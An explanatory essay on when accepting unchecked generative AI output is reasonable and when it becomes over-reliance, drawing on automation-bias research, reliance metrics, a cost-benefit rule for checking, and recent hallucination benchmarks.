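# Accepting imperfect AI output: when it is reasonable and when it becomes over-reliance

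## What it means to accept imperfect output, and when that is over-reliance

Generative AI systems write answers, summaries, letters and computer code, and some of what they write is wrong. People often know this and use the output anyway, because little depends on it or because somebody will revise it later. This can be a sensible way to save time, or it can be over-reliance, a term researchers were already using in the 1990s for people's dealings with automated control systems. Which it is depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, what harm an error would do and to whom, and whether someone could find the error with reasonable effort.

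Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a forty-page study is worth reading. On Monday she asks an AI system for a summary, reads it in two minutes and decides the study can wait. On Friday she pastes two paragraphs of the summary into a report for a client. One figure in them is wrong, and the summary leaves out that the study covered only one region.

Accepting an AI system's output, here the assistant's summary, means using it without first checking or correcting it, as the analyst did on both days. Checking is any effort to find out whether an output is right, from rereading the summary to working through the forty pages. The stakes are the loss that an undetected error would cause, whoever bears it. On Monday they were a missed study or a wasted afternoon, while on Friday they included a client's decision.

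*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the common definition of over-reliance, which is adopting an output that is wrong or delegating to a system where delegation is undesirable. Under-reliance is rejecting or redoing output that was good enough. The analyst would have under-relied if she had thrown away a sound summary and read a study she did not need. Appropriate reliance usually means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

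In all these terms, reliance is something a person does. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from trust with the example of a bank customer who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The vocabulary for over-reliance comes from research on cockpits, control rooms and alarms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Misuse leads people to monitor automation badly or make biased decisions. The researchers found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and operators stop heeding an alarm that is often false.

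Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied misuse under the name automation bias, which they described as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person follows the aid instead of looking for other evidence and weighing it. This results in two kinds of error. An error of commission is following an aid's wrong instruction without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. The analyst's wrong figure is a commission error, because the study was available to check. The missing remark about the single region led to an omission error, which is hard to guard against because nothing in the summary shows that the remark is missing.

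Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both the errors and the overall benefit of relying on an imperfect automated aid. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the instruments were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though their gauges showed the correct information. Over all 100 events, however, they averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for students who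 had only the instruments.

These were students earning course credit on a toy task, but professionals made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported on airline pilots who flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, though they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

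Simple remedies did little to reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced omission or commission errors, and telling participants they must verify the aid's directives made no reliable difference. Teaching people about the two kinds of error lowered commission errors from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors.

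In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The aim is calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of those capabilities, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific to particular functions. The analyst, for example, might reasonably trust an assistant for the gist of a study and much less for its figures.

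Calibrating trust is only part of avoiding over-reliance, because trust influences how much people rely on an aid but doesn't determine it. The students in Skitka's study thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its bad instructions.

### What generative AI changes

Most research on reliance has studied outputs that are either true or false, such as a cockpit aid's report that a gauge is in the red zone. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu) identifies two assumptions behind this research: that somebody knows the correct answer in advance, and that an output is wholly right or wholly wrong. These assumptions don't fit a summary with nine sound sentences and one false one, or career advice with no agreed standard of correctness.

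It also becomes harder to say what a person has relied on. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept an assistant's argument but reject its recommendation, or trust the general direction of a text while doubting one claim in it. In a long conversation, the assistant's wording and framing also become part of the user's ideas, so there may be no single moment when the user accepted anything.

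According to Passi and colleagues, generative AI produces long, impressive text so quickly that checking it becomes a burden, and users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. A wrong figure in the analyst's summary looks the same as a right one. Checking is harder still because the same request can produce a different output the next time.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging outcomes instead of outputs. They define over-reliance as relying on the assistant and failing to get the outcome one wanted. This definition works better for partly correct text, since the summary with the wrong figure may still have served its purpose on Monday. But it still means judging people by how things turned out, and there is a more basic objection to that.

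### A bad result and a bad decision

Whether someone had good reason to accept an AI's answer is a separate question from whether the answer was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted output that was correct and rejected output that was not. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted the AI's recommendation when she could expect it to do better than she would, and rejected it otherwise.

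They argue for grading the strategy rather than the outcome. Consulting the best doctor in the world is not a mistake just because the treatment went badly. Two loan applicants may have identical files and receive the same prediction from an AI system, yet one repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, following the prediction was right in one case and wrong in the other, though no lender could have told the applicants apart. Similarly, if a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time, deferring to the AI when in doubt is sensible, but grading by outcome would still count the rare failure as over-reliance.

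Fok and Weld acknowledge that strategy-grading depends on the person's estimate of how she compares with the AI. If that estimate is poor, a policy that looks reasonable to her can lower performance. Their version also lets her only accept or reject the output, while in ordinary work she can usually check it.

Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, includes that option. Simulated users in this model, which Biswas built mainly to study how unchecked use spreads among people who observe one another, can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. One short calculation separates the two senses of over-reliance. Let an answer be right with probability 0.8, partly right with probability 0.1 and wrong with probability 0.1. A right answer scores 1, a partly right one ½ and a wrong one 0. Biswas's behavioural measure of over-reliance counts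 how far each unchecked answer falls short of 1, so the expected value for someone who accepts is

0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15.

Suppose that accepting is the best of the three options, because the user would do worse alone and checking would take more effort than its benefits would justify. A user who knows the odds exactly and makes the best choice still scores 0.15 for over-reliance, and better judgement could not lower that score. Biswas therefore prefers regret as the main measure, defined as the value a person loses compared with the best choice available at the time. This user's regret is zero because she made that choice.

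Over-reliance and regret can rank situations in opposite orders. In Biswas's simulations, users with a good assistant on hard tasks had an over-reliance score of only 0.119 but the highest regret of any group, 0.441, because they deferred too much and seldom used their own judgement. Users with a poor assistant on hard tasks scored 0.280 for over-reliance but 0.167 for regret, because their own answers would have been poor too. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real users, but they show that counting accepted errors can draw attention to the wrong problem.

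Over-reliance can refer to a bad result, where the person accepted something wrong, or to a bad decision, where she accepted something without checking it when it was worth checking. The analyst's Monday reading was probably a good decision, though it had a bad result if one counts the wrong figure. Pasting the paragraphs into the client's report on Friday would have been a bad decision even if every figure had turned out correct.

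### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments record results by asking for each answer twice. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. They can adopt the advice or override it, which means rejecting it after seeing it. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this sequence. The first answer shows whether the participant already agreed with the AI. If they did, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer from the final answer that they relied on the advice.

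Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on the cases of disagreement. Relative AI reliance takes the questions on which the first answer was wrong and the advice right, and gives the share in which the person switched to the advice. Relative self-reliance takes the questions on which the first answer was right and the advice wrong, and gives the share in which the person kept her own answer. An invented participant who answers 40 yes-or-no questions shows how they work:

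| First answer | Advice | Questions | What the participant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 20 | Keeps the shared answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Keeps the shared answer |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | Switches to the advice in 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | Keeps the first answer in 3 |

Her relative AI reliance is 6/10, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 3/6, or 50%. A cruder measure that looked only at final answers would suggest over-reliance in 70% of the cases where the advice was wrong, because her final answer matched it on 7 of those 10 questions. But on 4 of those 7, she had made the same mistake unaided.

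For reliance to count as appropriate overall, Schemmer and colleagues also require that the person with advice do better than either the person or the AI alone. The participant gets 26 of 40 right by herself and the assistant gets 30. Together they reach 29, so she would have done better to copy all of the assistant's answers. If she had switched in 8 of the 10 cases where only the assistant was right, and kept her answer in 4 of the 6 where only she was right, she would have scored 32 and met the standard.

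In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. In the group that received bare advice, relative AI reliance was 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%, which the researchers interpreted as severe under-reliance with a good ability to reject wrong advice. The figures can also be read as showing that participants mostly stuck to their first answers and hardly told good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), which applies the same approach to language models, divides the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means that a person follows both equally often. The hotel-review group switched to right advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time, a ratio of roughly 1.05. The task was also hard for these participants, who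 were right only 55.5% of the time unaided, and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong.

A single combined score can mislead in the other direction, because it rises when people simply follow advice more often, as long as the advice is right more often than not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

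The answer-first design is also limited as a guide to everyday use. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues (2024), explicitly assumes that the person can form her own prediction before she consults the AI. The analyst asked for a summary because she had not read the study, so she had no first answer to keep or abandon, and neither of the two measures applies to her. Participants in these experiments also think about the question before they see the advice, which may make them more careful than someone who goes straight to the assistant. For open-ended work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other evidence, such as how much of a draft the user changes, whether she opens the sources, and how often she catches errors that researchers have planted in the text.

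## Working out whether checking is worth its cost

Accepting an assistant's output unchecked is a bad decision when a check would have been worth more than it cost. This depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the output contains a serious error, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of a check, which is usually somebody's time. Checks miss some errors, so let d be the catch rate, the share of errors that a check finds.

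A person who accepts the output loses p × L on average. A person who checks it pays c and still loses p × (1 − d) × L on average, through the errors that slip past. Checking is therefore cheaper when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The left-hand side is the value of the check, meaning the loss it prevents on average.

Suppose the analyst asks an assistant to draft a memo. The figures here are invented. The draft has a 5% chance of containing a serious error. Comparing it with the source documents would cost $40 of her time and find 60% of such errors. An undetected error costs $200 in confusion and rework if the memo stays inside the firm, and $5,000 if it goes to a client.

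| | Internal memo | Client memo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an undetected error (L) | $200 | $5,000 |
| Average loss if she accepts (p × L) | $10 | $250 |
| Average loss that remains if she checks | $4 | $100 |
| Value of the check (p × d × L) | $6 | $150 |
| Cost of the check (c) | $40 | $40 |

She should accept the internal memo and check the client's, even though the text and its error rate are the same. The break-even loss is $40 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about $1,333. She doesn't need an exact figure for L, since she only needs to judge whether an error would cost clearly more or less than that.

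Fixing an error also costs money, so a fuller version of the rule subtracts the repair cost from L. If a repair costs $100, the check on the client memo is worth $147 instead of $150, so this adjustment matters only when repairs are expensive compared with the loss.

Factories have long used a similar rule to decide whether to inspect the parts they buy. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the version in *Out of the Crisis*, by the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a faulty one. If the share of faulty parts is higher than this ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is lower, none. This is the same as the memo rule when the catch rate is 100%.

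In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. A faulty circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. The actual share was 0.015%, and the needless tests added nearly $18 to the cost of each television. In another example, a department store made only one mistake per thousand transactions, but a mistake cost $500 to correct and an inspection cost $0.25. Inspecting every transaction was cheaper in that case, so a low error rate doesn't justify skipping checks unless the cost of the errors is also known.

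The analyst could also write the memo herself. If checking the draft took nearly as long as writing it, the assistant would save her little time. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies this point to companies. It argues that a tool is worth using even when people review all its output, if checking takes much less work than producing, as in copying fields from documents. When the work is mostly judgement, checking takes nearly as much work as deciding, and the tool is not worth using.

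*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares AI-assisted work with unaided work using published results from management consultants. On a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred tasks. The assistant was therefore worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to deal with later.

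### How long to check

Under the memo rule, a check has a fixed length, but a person can read for two minutes or for an hour. Lijo models checking as a search in which an error that is present takes some average time to find, and longer searches bring diminishing returns. In the main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 9 minutes when 5% of drafts are wrong and about 20 minutes when 50% are.

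The same curve can refine the memo example. If $40 of searching finds 60% of errors, the average error takes about $44 of searching to find. The best check on the client memo would then cost about $76 and find 83% of errors, for a net gain of $130 instead of $110. For the internal memo, even the first dollar of checking would return only about 23 cents. In practice, a quick glance may return more because some errors are obvious.

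In Lijo's model, as long as the assistant's error rate stays above the threshold, a person who knows that rate and checks for the best length of time lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, regardless of how often the assistant makes mistakes. A more accurate assistant therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the person checks less. Making errors easier to find lowers the threshold, so fewer get through.

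An experiment in the same paper tested parts of this on an AI reviewer, so its results aren't direct evidence about people. The reviewer checked briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. Its instructions said that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours, which made a full check worthwhile at error rates above 4.5%. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but in 96% of its reviews it looked up either none of the figures or all nine. A single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors Lijo planted.

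### Conditions for accepting without a check

Accepting AI output is easiest to justify when the loss from an error is small or somebody can reverse it. If the analyst can withdraw a faulty internal memo with one email, L is the effort of sending that email plus any harm the memo did before she sent it. A later reviewer can also reduce the loss, but only if they find the error.

Accepting output unchecked is also safer when errors are easy to notice. A user whose script crashes loses a few minutes, but she may rely on a wrong total for months if the script runs normally. The probability in the rule should therefore include only errors that would go unnoticed without a check until they did harm. Suppose that four in five of the serious errors in the client memo would be obvious as soon as the analyst opened it. The chance of a hidden error would fall from 5% to 1%, and the check, which costs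 $40, would be worth at most $30. It would probably be worth less, since hidden errors are also harder to find with a deliberate check.

The user should be competent in the subject. When a check finds few errors, the arithmetic may show that it isn't worth its cost, but that doesn't make it reasonable to accept the output. Suppose the analyst knew little about the topic and her reading found only 10% of errors. Her check on the client memo would be worth $25, less than it cost, which is a reason to skip it. The memo still wouldn't be safe to send, because the average loss would still be $250. If a colleague could find 80% of errors for $100, the colleague's check would be worth $200 and she should ask for it. Otherwise she might write a shorter memo on what she does know, or send nothing.

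Finally, the loss should not fall on people who have not agreed to bear it. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the software developer Willison (2025) applies this condition to "vibe coding", which he defines as building software with a language model without reviewing the code. He recommends it for low-stakes projects but warns about code that handles passwords or private data, code that burdens other people's services, and anything that other people will use. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) says that unreviewed code is fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but "grossly irresponsible" in software for others.

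L should include losses to others. The American judge Hand (1947) used almost the same formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* to decide when a barge owner had been careless. The barge had broken loose in a busy harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's formula, an owner who omits a precaution is liable if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the injury, L.

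Hand's formula doesn't include a catch rate, but he did consider what an attendant could have achieved. The crew who adjusted the mooring lines would have ignored the attendant's protests. But the attendant could have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the barge afloat. Hand ruled that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

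Consent is also required, but the formula doesn't account for it. Adding up everyone's losses could justify saving the analyst $40 by exposing a client to an average loss of $30. The client might reasonably object, particularly if nobody had told them the memo was an unchecked AI draft.

### Where the rule strains

The rule uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare and very large losses. Suppose the client memo also has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing an error that would cost the firm $1 million, and that the $40 check would find it 60% of the time. The check is worth $30 against this error, so this error alone does not justify checking. But if the chance is 1 in 2,000, the check is worth $300. The decision depends on which probability is right, and the analyst has no way to tell. A loss that would close the firm is also worse than the average suggests, because the firm would no longer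 exist to benefit from the $40 savings on later memos.

Limiting the loss an error can cause may be better than hunting for the error. Willison mentions people who built a feature on a paid online service with no billing limit and ran up thousands of dollars in charges. A limit would have capped the loss whether or not anyone found the bug.

To decide whether a check is worthwhile, the analyst also needs to know whether errors in different outputs share a cause. If she uses the assistant's internal memo as a template for 50 others, each of which would cause a $200 loss if the template were wrong, one check of the template protects against a $10,000 loss. That check is worth $300, though checking any single memo was worth only $6. If the assistant instead wrote 50 separate memos with unrelated errors, she would need 50 checks to protect them all, and none would be worthwhile.

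A check can also fail for the same reason the original output did. An assistant that misreads a table may misread it again when someone asks it to review its own summary. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the systems have correlated blind spots. The rule's catch rate may therefore be high overall but close to zero for the errors the assistant makes.

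Deming's rule assumes a stable process with a known share of faults, p, but people usually do not know p, and the evidence on how well they estimate it is mixed. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means sampling often enough to know that the supplier's process remains stable. Papadakis, an engineer who analysed several manufacturing cases, calls continuous monitoring a critical assumption. In several of those cases, the factory never improved its process enough to stop inspecting every item. An AI assistant's error rate may change when its provider updates it or when the user asks for a new kind of work, so a good record on last month's memos may not apply to this month's.

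Lijo calculates how much evidence a person would need before giving up checks. If thorough audits find no errors in n drafts, the person can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. For the client memo, the $40 check costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 1.33%, so the person would need about 225 clean audits. These would cost at least $9,000, at $40 or more each. For the internal memo, the threshold is 33%, and eight clean audits would be enough. The evidence needed to justify relaxing therefore increases with the stakes.

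When p is uncertain, the time lost to a wrong estimate depends on whether the estimate is too low or too high. In Lijo's example, a person who believes the assistant errs a tenth as often as it does loses 33.5 minutes per task, including the time the extra errors take up later. Someone who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses 7 minutes. These figures hold when the error rate is well above the threshold, but they support checking somewhat too much when in doubt.

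Excessive trust led the AI reviewer to miss errors. When its instructions gave the error rate as 3% instead of the true 30%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures than when they gave the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. Skipping the check would have been the correct choice if the rate had been 3%. A further instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not measurably help.

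Experienced people can drift into the same position. In 2026 Willison, a software engineer for 25 years, wrote that he no longer reviewed every line of AI-written code, even for production systems, because the tools had become so reliable on routine work. He compares this with using another team's software without reading it, but notes that a team, unlike an AI tool, has a reputation to lose. He adds that each unreviewed success raises the risk of trusting the tool at the wrong moment. His lower estimate of p may well be correct for routine code, but applying it to less routine code is dangerous.

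### When the person who decides does not bear the loss

So far the analyst has counted the whole $5,000 as a loss. Suppose she would personally bear only $1,000 of it, perhaps through a smaller bonus, while her firm and the client bore the rest. A check would then be worth $30 to her. Since it costs her $40 of effort, she would accept the draft unchecked, even though the check is worth $150 to all three together.

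Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict in a mathematical model of a worker and the institution that employs her. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI without checking, or delegate it and check. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. Her value from checking is

(1 − p_a) × [(b + l) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s).

Here p_a is the chance that the AI does the task correctly, so 1 − p_a corresponds to p in the memo rule. Success brings a benefit b and failure a loss l, so turning a failure into a success is worth b + l to the worker. But her own attempt has a cost C_w and succeeds only with probability p_w. The square brackets therefore contain her average gain from finding an error, which corresponds to L minus the cost of repair. Her checking effort s ranges from 0 to 1. At that effort, the catch rate is φ(s)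 and the cost of checking is C_v(s).

Two more symbols describe the worker's abilities. Her verification reliability, α, determines how many errors she finds for a given effort. Her execution efficiency, β, determines how cheaply she does the task by hand. Huang and colleagues chose default values that make the conflict visible, and with β set to 0.5 these are:

| Quantity | Worker | Institution |
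|---|---|---|
| Benefit of success (b) | 8 | 14 |
| Loss from failure (l) | 6 | 12 |
| Cost of doing the task by hand (C_w) | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Cost of checking with effort s | s | 0.3 × s |

The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost. The institution bears 30% of the worker's effort costs, for example through pay. The catch rate is φ(s) = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2αs).

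With these settings, the worker's value from checking is

0.35 × (14 × 0.75 − 2.5) × φ(s) − s = 2.8 × φ(s) − s.

For a small effort s, the catch rate is about 2αs, so the first bit of checking brings the worker a benefit of 5.6αs for s of effort. This is worthwhile only if α is greater than 1 / 5.6, or about 0.18. Further effort brings diminishing returns, so a worker whose α is below that level is better off not checking at all. Even with maximum effort, she would find at most about a quarter of the AI's errors.

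She then compares working by hand with delegating unchecked:

- by hand, her utility is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0;
- delegating unchecked, it is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1.

Delegating is better for her, because the effort she saves outweighs the extra failures. For the institution, the same two choices give:

- by hand, 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 6.75;
- delegated unchecked, 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9.

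The worker gains 1.1 and the institution loses 1.85. In the paper's example, the institution also requires a value of at least 6.4 from a worker, so AI makes a previously adequate worker inadequate. These numbers follow from the chosen settings and do not measure any real workplace, but they show that accepting AI output can be rational for the user and bad for whoever bears the loss. The worker in the model has no automation bias, since she knows the AI's accuracy exactly and makes the best choice for herself. Huang and colleagues find that harmful delegation would become more common if she overestimated that accuracy.

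Greater skill at checking can resolve the conflict. When α is 0.5, the worker does best by checking with an effort of about 0.67, and she finds 40% of the errors. Her utility rises to about 3.6 and the institution's to about 7.3, so both do better than without AI. When α is between about 0.18 and 0.37, however, she checks a little, but the institution still does worse than it did before AI. An institution that sees its workers checking therefore cannot assume that they check as much as it would want.

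A more accurate AI can leave an institution worse off. Suppose a worker is fast by hand (β = 0.8) and poor at checking (α = 0.1). When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does best by hand, with a utility of 3.5 against 3.1 for delegating. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, delegating gives her 3.8, so she switches. The institution's utility then falls from 7.2 to 6.2, because the AI is still less accurate than she is by hand (75%).

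Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using a clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 44.7% of cases without AI and 39.5% with it, but took about a third less time with AI. Huang and colleagues calculate that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. With these fitted values, the model predicts that the clinician would do best to work without AI, so the case is not an example of delegation that is rational for the worker but harmful to the institution. The drop in accuracy is only two cases, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than a test.

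Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to whole economies. In their theoretical model, AI systems produce work faster than people can verify it. Deploying unverified systems then becomes rational for individual firms, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. Among other remedies, they propose liability rules that make firms pay for the resulting losses. Within a workplace, Huang and colleagues consider paying workers for the checking their institution can observe. In the β = 0.5 example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort would lower the α at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14.

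### The objection that people do not calculate

The checking rule is a standard for judging decisions, and a person can meet it by habit or rough judgement, just as a driver can keep a safe distance without calculating it. Few people calculate probabilities before forwarding a memo, and doing so for every AI answer would soon use up the time the assistant had saved. That is a sound objection to the rule as a description of what people do. Baron (2012) replies to objections of this kind in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* by separating standards for judging decisions from theories of how people decide and methods for helping them decide better.

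Baron also warns against treating a standard as a procedure, because the time spent calculating may cost more than a better decision would gain. The average loss from accepting the internal memo is $10, and spending a few minutes estimating p and d could cost the analyst more than that.

People seem to respond to the quantities in the rule. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers paid more. The paper concludes that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice about effort. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, a quarter of participants said they decided whether to verify an answer based on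 the likely consequences of an error, while 11% said they never verified. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would have a greater impact and when their own knowledge was less help in judging it.

Neither study shows that people check the right amount. Someone may check more when the stakes rise and still check far too little. This is why Baron insists on justifying a standard independently of what people do.

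A shorter form of the rule needs almost no calculation. With the memo's error rate and catch rate, checking is worthwhile if an undetected error would cost more than about 33 times as much as the check. Ten minutes of reading is therefore worthwhile for an error that would take a full working day to fix, but not for one that would take an hour.

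## Estimating how likely the output is wrong

The memo example assumed a 5% chance of a serious error. A real user has to estimate that chance, p, and she can learn little from the output because a wrong answer usually reads like a right one. Published tests give her a starting point, but failure rates for leading models in late 2026 ranged from 2% on one set of mathematics problems to 100% on one research organisation's office work. She needs to know what a test measured before she can use its figures.

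### What a "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, puts factual questions to AI models on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that they kept only questions that challenge leading models, and that the models must answer from memory without search tools. One of the test's results is the "hallucination rate", which is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use since October 2026, defines it as

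wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

This formula excludes questions the model answers correctly. The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer to the remaining questions instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on the test, with 79% of questions right at its top setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. The other 9% of its responses were partly right or were refusals. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that weren't fully right, was therefore 12/21, or about 57%. The table compares it with an invented model that gets far fewer questions right but refuses more often.

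| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 30 |
| Wrong | 12 | 7 |
| Partly right or not attempted | 9 | 63 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 10% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 7% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 13% | 19% |

The last row treats partly right answers as refusals, which makes little difference here. This row is the closest to p because a user decides whether to accept an answer only when she gets one. The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate, but when it does answer, it is more likely to be wrong.

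Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%, followed by a small model called LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model could score 0% by refusing every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. The 13% rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is for hard questions answered from memory. Someone who asks easier questions, or lets the assistant search for the answer, would probably see fewer errors.

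Artificial Analysis (2025) attributes guessing partly to how developers test their models. Most tests reward right answers but don't penalize wrong ones, so a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by refusing. The AA-Omniscience net score deducts a point for each wrong answer, so the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and guessing raises the score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

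Better scoring would not remove every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the usual first stage of training produces a model that makes errors even if the training text contains none. To write only valid answers, a model must in effect tell them from invalid ones, and for some questions its training data do not make that possible.

These rates can change greatly within a year. In late 2025 The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the newer model knew more. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the 88% is not directly comparable with the 4% for Gemini 4. Still, a user who formed an opinion of an assistant in 2025 should not rely on that opinion now.

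### One model, different work

The same model can be almost perfect at one kind of work and unreliable at another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer. Many people would find the mathematics far harder.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks that its own staff do. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards they apply to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If an employee had handed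 in the same work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision in every case.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for newer models on the same test. Again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, so a model's overall ranking is a poor guide to its error rate on a particular job.

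By Epoch's standard all of the outputs were faulty, so p was 100%, not the 35% that a score of 65% might suggest. Someone who wanted only a rough first draft might have found many of them good enough. The user therefore has to decide what counts as a serious error before she can estimate how common such errors are.

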